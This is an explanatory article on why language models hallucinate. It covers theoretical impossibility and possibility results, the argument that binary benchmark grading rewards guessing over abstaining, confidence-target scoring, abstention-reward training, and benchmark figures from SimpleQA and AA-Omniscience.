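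They object that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still almost never be wrong. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on forever. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth is wrong on infinitely many questions, but a user has less than a one-in-a-million chance of asking one of them.

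Suzuki and colleagues first strengthen the negative result by proving that there is a single truth on which every possible model errs infinitely often. No program can compute this truth, since that program would be a model that never errs. They then prove that enough good training data can still make the probability of error as small as one likes, whatever the truth is and however often people ask each question.

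The proof uses a program that memorises its training examples and returns an empty string for anything else. Very long questions are rare, so nearly all questions fall below some fixed length. There are only finitely many questions up to that length, so a large enough training set will almost certainly include nearly all of those that people actually ask. The empty string gets no special credit as an abstention, so the theorem is about giving right answers, which is harder than avoiding wrong ones.

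The proof requires more training examples than there are possible strings of 20 characters, which number more than 10^28 with 26 letters and a space. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case without assuming something about how language works. The training answers must be reliable too, and the examples must come from the same distribution as users' questions. Nobody could build a useful assistant this way. The researchers instead use the result to argue that if a model's errors are frequent enough to matter, the cause must be its data or its algorithm, because the diagonal argument is compatible with an error rate of almost zero.

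This result is compatible with the singleton bound. The memorising program fails only on questions missing from its training data, so its error rate is at most the missing mass. For a fixed source of text, the missing mass and the minimum error rate implied by the singleton bound both shrink towards zero as the training set grows, but they can still be well above zero at any realistic training set size.

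### Validity and breadth

The third argument concerns what a model can learn from valid examples alone. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe generation as a game played with a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, each a set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one language, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually including every one. After each string, the algorithm must output a new string, and it is never told whether its output is in K. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to K. If K is the set of true statements, any output outside K is a hallucination.

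Their main theorem shows that one algorithm succeeds for every list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The algorithm can produce valid new strings for ever without knowing what K is. This is surprising because E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that, in general, no algorithm can work out which language is K.

Avoiding errors narrows the range of outputs, as a simplified version of one of their examples shows. Let the strings be whole numbers, and let K be either all whole numbers, positive and negative, or all whole numbers from some starting point upwards. After seeing −3, 0 and 5, an algorithm can safely answer 6, then 7, then 8, because these belong to every candidate that fits the examples. It can't safely answer −4, since K might start at −3. If it always names a number larger than any it has seen, it never makes an error, but it also never produces a new negative number.

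In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether an algorithm could have both consistency and breadth. An algorithm is consistent if, as its training set grows, the probability that it can output anything invalid or already seen goes to zero. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every unseen valid string goes to one. A model that can only say "I am a language model" never hallucinates, but it has no breadth.

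In the whole-number example, no algorithm can eventually be both valid and broad. Suppose the adversary has revealed −3 and then reveals only larger numbers. K may start at −3, so a valid algorithm must at some point rule out everything lower. Once it does, the adversary reveals −4 and repeats the process. The adversary eventually reveals every whole number, so K is the full set, but the algorithm has repeatedly ruled out infinitely many valid numbers.

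Kalavasis and colleagues prove a general version for programs that write one token at a time, including language models connected to tools such as a code interpreter. If no algorithm can identify K from the list of candidates, no such program can achieve both consistency and breadth. Gold's work and later results imply that most interesting lists meet this condition.

Breadth is very demanding here because it requires being able to produce every valid string. In *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025), Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei considered algorithms that produce only a share of them. They found one that eventually makes no errors and still covers at least one-eighth of K, measured as a long-run share of K's strings listed in a fixed order. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), researchers have since established sharp bounds for the standard version of the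 problem.

An algorithm can also handle more languages if it is allowed some errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every permitted error rate and level of coverage, there is a list of languages that an algorithm can handle at those settings but not at any stricter ones. It is still unknown when an algorithm can gain coverage by accepting a higher error rate, so the theory doesn't yet show how much coverage a given increase in errors would add.

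The conflict disappears if the algorithm also receives invalid strings labelled as invalid. In the whole-number example, it can treat K as containing every whole number until −4, say, is labelled invalid. If −3 has already appeared as a valid string, K must start at −3. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with such negative examples, consistency and breadth are compatible for every list whose members can be numbered. They see this as a theoretical reason for post-training with human feedback, which can supply information about bad outputs that ordinary text lacks.

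### A system that never hallucinates

Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their system answers questions stored in a database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for well-formed sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The system never hallucinates if the database is correct. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because pretraining keeps those models calibrated.

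The counterexample refutes the claim that every system that answers questions must sometimes state falsehoods, but it doesn't show that a useful assistant could avoid them. The system it describes can't summarise a report or draft a letter, and it may decline to answer a question that is in its database if the user words it differently. Someone also has to check every entry and update it when the facts change.

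A model that learned its facts from text faces a harder choice because it is rarely certain. Suppose a well-calibrated model receives 100 questions. It is 99% confident in its answers to 60 of them, 80% confident in 30 and 10% confident in the remaining ten. If it answers only the first 60, it can expect fewer than one error. Answering the next 30 should add 24 correct answers and six wrong ones. Answering the last ten should add one correct answer and nine wrong ones, so the model loses little by abstaining from those. To guarantee no errors, it would also have to decline the first 60, which it almost always gets right.

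If a model can distinguish its weak guesses from its strong ones, it can avoid most of its errors by abstaining, while losing few correct answers. Removing the last few errors means losing many more.

Developers might also change pretraining, since base models' errors follow from its objective. In IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, suggests that pretraining could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction, but warns that this might have other unwanted effects.

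### "Intrinsic" in the proofs and in the press

Each proof that hallucination is unavoidable applies to a narrower class than all language models. Kalai and colleagues show that calibrated base models must hallucinate when they have learned from limited data. The diagonal argument shows that any program that must answer every computable question will make errors, and the breadth theorem shows the same for certain generators that must cover every valid string after seeing only valid ones. An assistant doesn't have to meet any of these conditions. None of the proofs supports the idea that random sampling is the root cause of hallucination.

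Press accounts of the OpenAI paper often omit these conditions. In the journal *Le Grand Continent*, Victor Storchan's *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* presents hallucinations as inherent in the statistical architecture of language models, and as a defining feature of AI rather than a defect. But the OpenAI paper's argument doesn't depend on architecture, and it treats hallucinations as inevitable only in base models. Storchan also writes that the researchers prove that a larger training corpus can't eliminate the errors. The paper doesn't prove this, because its bound depends on the singleton rate, which may fall as a corpus grows.

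Other accounts focus on incentives. IBM's article describes hallucination as a side effect of how researchers measure progress, and Duke University Libraries' *It's 2026. Why Are LLMs Still Hallucinating?* (2026) lists tests that reward guessing as the first of four causes. These accounts are closer to the paper's explanation of why assistants still hallucinate, but they omit the proof that base models would make errors even if every test rewarded abstention.

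Gutschick (2026) combines the two readings in *AI is designed to hallucinate*, a short piece for the radio station KRWG. He says that wrong answers are "built in" because developers reward models for never saying "I don't know", and concludes that AI will always be flawed. The conclusion doesn't follow, since developers can change what they reward. But Gutschick argues that they might not want to, because users would leave for a competitor that gave them a definite answer, even a wrong one. There is some evidence for this claim about users. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) in which many users preferred confident or unmarked falsehoods to an explicit admission of ignorance.

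## Why does later training leave hallucinations in place?

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of them abstained or asked where the letters came from. (The Production Guild of Great Britain has those initials.)

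All three assistants had been through post-training, which does remove some hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the outputs people prefer, made models less prone to common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training also doesn't have to preserve the calibration that makes base models err, so developers can teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have only partly done so because most of the tests they use to compare models favour guessing.

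### Why guessing beats abstaining

Binary grading gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that guessed would earn about 27 points and make about 9,973 false statements. A model that always abstained would make no false statements, but it would score zero and rank below the model that guessed.

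Kalai and colleagues prove that the same holds for any question and any state of knowledge (their Observation 1). Each question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A binary grader gives every abstention 0 and every other response either 0 or 1, with at least one response getting 1. The model knows that the grading is binary but not which responses will score 1, so it assigns a probability to each possible grader. Whatever those probabilities are, some other response always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

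The proof starts from the fact that every possible grader accepts at least one response that isn't an abstention. Across all such responses, the probabilities of being correct therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a probability above zero. Its expected score is also above zero, while every abstention has an expected score of zero.

The result also applies to models that can search the web. If a search doesn't find the answer, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

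Suppose two models have the same knowledge. Model A abstains whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates. Model B gives the same answers as A when A is sure, and guesses otherwise. B gets every point A gets, plus a few from lucky guesses, so a developer who picks the model with higher accuracy will pick B.

### Nine benchmarks out of ten

The paper acknowledges that Observation 1 is mathematically trivial. It matters only if influential tests use binary grading. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined two leaderboards that combine several tests, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and two prominent individual benchmarks, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Of the ten benchmarks this covered, nine used binary grading.

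| Benchmark | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
| BBH | Choosing the right option or matching the reference exactly | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | A final answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Choosing the right option or giving an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | None |
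| SWE-bench | A software fix that passes the tests | None |
| WildBench | A rating from 1 to 10 by a grader model | Partial |

Even WildBench, the exception, may score a response containing hallucinations above a plain "I don't know". Its instructions give a 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, and a 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which probably includes "I don't know".

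Several of these benchmarks also rely on grader models, which sometimes accept long wrong answers to mathematical problems, so a model can earn a point for a guess even when the guess is wrong.

The ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for prominence. HELM contains hundreds of evaluations, and a few accept "I don't know". One of these, a test of social bias, includes a question about who probably planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. But that test is on HELM's safety leaderboard, which gets less attention than its capabilities leaderboard.

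Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often its answers are right. This is no substitute for penalising wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues explain in the *Nature* version of their paper. A model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero, yet it hallucinates on every question.

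### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's post about the paper, also by Kalai and colleagues, illustrates the incentive by comparing two of the company's models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison, first with the questions unchanged and then with an added instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit.

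| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI's post | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's post | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, later run | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, later run | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the figures from OpenAI's post, o4-mini has the higher accuracy by two percentage points, but it also answers 49 more questions in every hundred incorrectly. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first and would not show the difference in errors.

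GPT-5 is still far from reliable. It attempted 48% of the questions and got 26% of all questions wrong, so 54% of its answers were wrong, compared with 76% for o4-mini. Its overall error rate was lower than o4-mini's mostly because it answered fewer questions.

The later run provides some evidence that GPT-5-mini was abstaining mostly on questions it would have answered wrongly. Without an instruction to guess, it answered 36.8% of the questions, and 43% of those answers were correct. With the instruction, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, but this added only 5.8 percentage points of correct answers, so roughly 9% of the extra answers were right. This figure is approximate because the instruction may also have changed some of the answers the model would have given anyway. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

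The figures show that a model can give a very large number of wrong answers for little gain in accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading, because the two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to abstain. We also can't tell from the figures whether anyone at OpenAI preferred o4-mini because of its accuracy on a test like this.

### Confidence targets

Some exams, such as India's JEE and formerly the American SAT, deduct marks for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose scoring language models the same way and stating the rule in each question. The question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

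If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a model that is 30% confident:

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score from answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 − 0.70 × 1 = −0.40 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.30 − 0.70 × 3 = −1.80 | Abstain |

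The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula and the *Nature* version both give 3. With a penalty of 2, the break-even confidence is two-thirds, so a model that is 70% confident should answer despite the 75% target.

Researchers have penalised wrong answers for decades, usually without telling the model the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want it stated because otherwise no single model can be best. A model that guesses more often scores higher than its rivals if the hidden penalty is small but lower if it is large, and developers can argue indefinitely about which penalty is fair. If each question states the confidence target t that the penalty implies, the best policy is always to answer when confidence is above t and abstain when it isn't. They call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing how often a model is right and wrong at different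 targets, without asking the model to state a probability.

They also want the targets added to mainstream tests such as SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test would not change the incentive in the main tests, and a model that did well on it might still score worse on the others.

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with four reasoning models. They used a simple method of reducing hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows what happened when the questions did not mention scoring. (The shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores, to within about a percentage point.)

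| Model | Correct, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The method removed most of the wrong answers from three of the four models, but it lowered the accuracy of all four, so a team that reported accuracy would have had a reason not to adopt it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero.

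The result at zero penalty is weaker than it looks. Abstaining is pointless without a penalty, so the researchers instead had the model choose the better of its two answers. The gains were only one or two percentage points, and they came from the second attempt rather than from abstaining well.

Stating the rule also helped when the two-answer method wasn't used. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining from every question. The models generally abstained more as the target rose, but still far too little.

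### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

A penalty can help only if the model has some internal sign that an answer is doubtful. There is good evidence that models have such signs, although they don't always act on them.

Some of the older evidence comes from GPT-4, released in 2023. After reinforcement learning, its confidence on multiple-choice questions tracked its accuracy less closely than before. So the base model's probabilities carried usable information about its uncertainty, and later training made them a poorer guide. Kalai and colleagues also cite Kadavath and others (2022) as showing that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answers are correct.

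The two-answer experiment supports the same conclusion for much newer models. When GPT-5's two answers disagreed, they were usually wrong, so discarding them removed 30 percentage points of wrong answers and only 7 of correct ones. Information about which answers were likely to be wrong was therefore available from GPT-5 itself, but the model did not use it when it answered only once.

Anthropic's 2025 interpretability study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found part of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models. The researchers traced how groups of features (patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts) affect one another. In this model, features representing an inability to answer are active by default. When a question contains a familiar name, other features suppress them, and the model answers. To test this, the researchers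 asked about Michael Batkin, a name the model did not recognise, and switched on the features for a known answer. The model then claimed that he was a chess player instead of declining to answer.

Some confident errors occur partly because a model can recognize a name without having the fact requested. For example, its training data may include hundreds of pages that mention a scientist but none that give her birthday. Her name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal that a completely unknown name would be more likely to trigger, so the model produces a plausible date.

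*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence causally affects what models do. In part of the study, a model received its own earlier answer to a four-option question and, without any reasoning, rated its confidence in that answer by choosing one of ten bands, from "no chance" to "almost certain".

A model may also need less ability to recognize what it doesn't know than to answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can decline to answer, whereas a model that knows some has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

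### Training models to abstain

Binary grading affects training more directly when developers use it as a reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on questions whose answers a program can check. The model usually receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Some common algorithms sample several responses to each question, then make those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

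Suppose a model abstains six times, guesses correctly once and guesses wrongly once. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is 1/8. Training then reinforces the correct guess and discourages each abstention as strongly as the wrong guess. *KARL* (2026), which proposes a method for teaching models to abstain, notes that this type of standard training tends to make models more confident and less likely to abstain.

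The simplest remedy is to give a wrong answer a lower reward than an abstention. If the rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the average in the example is 0. Training still reinforces the correct guess but now discourages only the wrong one. *TIAR* (2026) reports that Wei and others (2025, not the SimpleQA paper) reduced hallucination rates by 19.1% using three-way rewards of this sort. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" across several models and datasets. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

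Most of these methods make models answer fewer questions. According to *KARL*, earlier methods that explicitly reward abstention reduce hallucination, but they also make models decline questions they could have answered, which lowers accuracy. Training can also fail altogether. If all eight responses in the example above were abstentions, they would earn the same reward, and the algorithm would have no better response to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines collapse in training that penalizes errors and proposes a fix.

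*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty also trains a model for only one compromise between accuracy and coverage (the share of questions answered), because each penalty corresponds to one confidence threshold. A model trained with a penalty of 1 learns to answer when it is more than 50% confident. That might suit a pub quiz, but someone checking a drug dose would want a much higher threshold, and the developer would have to retrain the model to get one.

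*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested three strategies, the first of which was to train a model with Kalai and colleagues' own instructions so that it would learn to follow whatever target it was given. For each training question, the researchers inserted a random target between 0 and 1 into the instructions and rewarded the model according to that target. Hallucination fell during training, but the model did not learn to use the target, and its refusal rate stayed much the same whatever the target was. It refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carried no penalty, and often performed worse than before training.

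This is a serious difficulty for the proposal, because it means a correct incentive doesn't automatically produce the intended behaviour. Better training methods may be able to overcome it. The October 2026 paper on explicit confidence targets reports that its method gives fine control over the target while largely preserving the model's general abilities, though this is the developers' own assessment.

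Other researchers reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, instead of making it choose between answering and abstaining. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that the two approaches are closely related. Suppose a model gives an answer and states a confidence of c. We can treat this as a decision to answer at every target below c and to abstain at every target above it. Adding up the scores over all targets, with a weight w(t) for each, gives a reward of f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong:

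f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

The paper proves that, for a wide range of weights, a model can't raise its expected reward by misstating its confidence. For example, if w(t) = 1 − t, a model that states confidence c earns f(c) = c − c²/2 for a right answer and g(c) = −c²/2 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is pc − c²/2, which is highest when c equals p. A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.045 points if it states 30%, and −0.135 if it states 90%. The highest possible expected reward is p²/2, which rises with p, so the model also gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

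When a model states its confidence, the user has to decide what to do with a doubtful answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding such answers may often be better, because some users ignore low-confidence warnings.

### Objections to the incentive account

One objection is that benchmarks don't train models, and OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that developers use scores throughout their work, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms, so models inherit biases in the scores. This is plausible, but their evidence concerns how benchmarks grade answers, and they don't trace a particular development decision to a benchmark score. The binary rewards used in reinforcement learning influence models more directly, and developers choose those rewards themselves. Three of the paper's four authors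 work or have worked at OpenAI, and blaming public leaderboards for much of the problem is convenient for a developer. That is a reason to distinguish the influence of benchmarks from that of training rewards, though not to reject the paper's mathematics.

The GPT-5 models also show that a developer can resist the incentive to guess if it accepts some loss of accuracy. OpenAI released a small model that abstained on half of SimpleQA while most prominent benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Binary grading therefore can't be the whole explanation for the errors that remain.

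*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the incentive argument but lists other sources of overconfidence. Human feedback can reward confident responses whether or not they are correct, so a model may learn to write detailed fabrications. Fine-tuning can concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer answers, which makes it appear more certain. Models also have no dedicated mechanism for distinguishing missing knowledge from an ambiguous question. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Gekhman and others (2024) in which fine-tuning on new information first lowered hallucination and later raised it. New benchmark scoring rules would not directly remove any of these causes or change the preferences of users who like definite answers.

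The four models' overconfidence on SimpleQA supports the same conclusion. The instructions offered 75% or 90% of full credit for abstaining, which is equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points for a wrong answer, and the models still answered too often. This suggests that developers will have to change how they train models as well as how they score them. It doesn't show that the models couldn't learn to follow such instructions, since developers presumably hadn't trained them to.

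Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100% in real use, because some questions, such as one about an unlisted birthday, have no answer that anyone could find. They are responding to the expectation that hallucinations will disappear as accuracy improves, since a model that is always right would never need to abstain. Even so, unanswerable questions may become a smaller share of what people ask as models improve, and the incentive to guess would then produce fewer errors.

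Confidence targets have limits, several of which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Users rarely state a target, so even a model that follows stated targets perfectly must still judge how cautious to be in ordinary conversation. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above abstaining and abstaining above a wrong answer, but don't specify by how much. The right penalty also depends on the consequences of an error, since an invented acronym does much less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. A scheme that recognizes only correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions also has no category for a useful hedge, such as "sometime in autumn" when asked for a birthday.

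### How far grading has changed

Prominent model reports and rankings have started to penalize wrong answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, used a net score that deducts a point for each wrong answer, as AA-Omniscience does. Artificial Analysis has included AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, the composite it uses to rank models. Guessing can therefore lower a model's place in a widely read ranking. However, any one test has a limited effect, because version 5.0 of the index combines nine evaluations.

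Kalai and colleagues consider the net score's 50% threshold better than a threshold of zero but unsuitable for some uses. Under that threshold, a medical or legal answer with a 51% chance of being right would count as worth giving.

Artificial Analysis has also changed how it scores legal work. Its version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, has 120 private tasks across 24 areas of practice. Version 1.1 checks each piece of work against the task's source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This removes the reward for fabrications that the judges detect, but it doesn't make a fabrication score lower than an honest omission. If omitting a detail would also lose the model all credit, inventing it still has the better expected score, because the judges might not notice.

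Elsewhere, accuracy is still usually the headline score. Kalai and colleagues point out that developers often report only accuracy on SimpleQA, although its creators did not intend it as a test of accuracy alone. They cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example. Artificial Analysis still runs GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, three of the nine benchmarks that the 2025 review found gave no credit for "I don't know".

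## How often are models wrong when they answer from memory?

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus, Grok 4 and GPT-5 wrongly answered between 31% and 49% of the specialist questions in AA-Omniscience. A year later, on a revised set of questions, the three highest-scoring models wrongly answered between about 5% and 22%. Newer models know more, but much of the improvement comes from declining to answer questions they would otherwise have got wrong.

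### Short questions without search

Researchers test a model's memory by asking it questions with short, fixed answers, without giving it documents or a search tool. These answers are easy to grade, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge in their SimpleQA paper that nobody knows whether a model that improves on short answers also makes fewer mistakes in long ones.

Wei and colleagues released SimpleQA in late 2024 because models had become so good at older question sets, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, that their scores no longer distinguished them. GPT-4o and Claude each got fewer than half of the new questions right. Scores have since risen, to 71% for Gemini 3 Pro in the runs Kalai and colleagues published.

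Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, so a grader could mark a correct answer wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of the original questions, some of them rewritten, with better instructions for the grader model. The smaller set gives less precise scores. For a model that gets half the questions right, the margin of sampling error is about three percentage points either way, compared with one and a half on the full set.

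Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a memory test called FACTS Parametric, named after the parameters in which a model stores what it has learned. The researchers began with questions that reflected the interests of many users. They required Wikipedia to support every answer, because it was probably in the models' pretraining data. If an answer could change over time, the question had to specify a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" They then kept only the questions that were still difficult for models.

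A wrong answer on FACTS Parametric therefore probably means the model failed to recall something in its training data, whereas on a test drawn from more obscure sources, the model may never have seen the fact. The error rate on FACTS Parametric doesn't estimate how often users get a wrong answer, because users also ask the easy questions that the researchers removed.

### How AA-Omniscience works

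Jackson and colleagues wanted a test closer to professional work than to trivia. Their original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. They estimate that these domains account for 44% of US wages. One example question in the grading instructions is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The correct answer is Faulkner County, but the model in the example confidently names Polk County.

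An automated system built on GPT-5 writes the questions, using facts from authoritative and mostly recent sources. It then revises or discards questions that are ambiguous or depend too heavily on one source. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because knowing that date has little to do with knowing Python. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the set was hard enough.

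This process makes it easy to add topics and replace old questions. However, Jackson and colleagues warn that the questions' wording may suit GPT-5 and related models. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries.

The test instructions are to give only the answer, and they state that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. They don't specify how much better, so a model can't work out the net score's 50% threshold from them.

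Grading is strict about details. If the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, "1.5" counts as wrong. If the reference answer for a company's profit is $28 million, "28.1 million" earns only partial credit because it is more precise than the reference.

At the launch in November 2025, a model that abstained from every question would have had a net score of zero and ranked fourth among 36 models. The model that abstained most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

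### From 5 to 44 in ten months

Only three models scored above zero at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Jackson and colleagues wrote in their announcement that every other model was more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a score of 13. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it was one of four models out of 40 with a positive score, and its accuracy was 14 percentage points higher than Grok 4's. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 33 by March 2026, but the published rates in the March results from Jackson and colleagues imply that fewer than 20 of the more than 200 models and settings scored above zero.

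The table shows some of the leading models on the original question set, along with GPT-5, which tied for the highest accuracy at launch. The shares of wrong answers and the last two Omniscience rates are calculated from rounded figures, so the shares may be off by about one percentage point and those two rates by about three.

| Model | Date | Correct | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Omniscience rate | Net score |
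|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Mar 2026 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mar 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Sep 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

A model can raise its net score by giving more correct answers or fewer wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro overtook Claude 4.1 Opus because it gave 20 more correct answers per hundred questions, even though it also gave nine more wrong ones. It hardly ever abstained.

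Gemini 3.1 Pro then doubled its predecessor's net score entirely by giving fewer wrong answers, which fell from 40% of all questions to 22%. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 55.3% compared with 55.9%.

The two Gemini models may still differ in how much factual knowledge they store. A model that guesses less should get fewer answers right by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a clearly right or wrong answer to 78% of the questions, compared with 96% for Gemini 3 Pro, yet its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Either it abstained almost only on questions it would have got wrong, or it stored somewhat more knowledge, which made up for the lost lucky guesses.

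GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z AI, is a more extreme case. Its predecessor, GLM-4.7, got 29% of the questions right and 64% wrong in the March results. GLM-5 got 27% right and only 25% wrong. Although GLM-5 was slightly less accurate, its net score was about 2, compared with −35 for GLM-4.7.

OpenAI's models did not become steadily more cautious. In the March data, GPT-5 had an Omniscience rate of 82% and GPT-5.1 had 51%, both at their high settings. GPT-5.2, at its extra-high setting, went back up to 80%. In April, Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-5.5 with the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a net score of only 20, because it answered 37% of all questions wrongly. Those wrong answers made up 86% of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as accurate and gave far fewer wrong answers.

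A model's Omniscience rate can also be high because the model has learned more answers. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 50%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 60 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its rate is now 75%, although it makes no more errors than before. So a rise in the rate doesn't prove that a model has started guessing more. In GPT-5.5's case, the overall error rate of 37% confirms that the model was guessing a great deal.

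Jackson and colleagues report that by 5 September GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 was one point behind, a gap within the margin of sampling error for 6,000 questions. Fable 5.1's score came mainly from knowledge. It gave about 12 more correct answers per hundred questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about two more wrong ones.

Astra's accuracy was outside the top three scores, which ranged from 65% to 67%, so it was at most about 65%. Its net score was 44, which puts its overall error rate at no more than about 21%, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. Higher accuracy can explain at most about eight of the 24 points by which Astra beat GPT-5.5, and the rest must come from giving fewer wrong answers.

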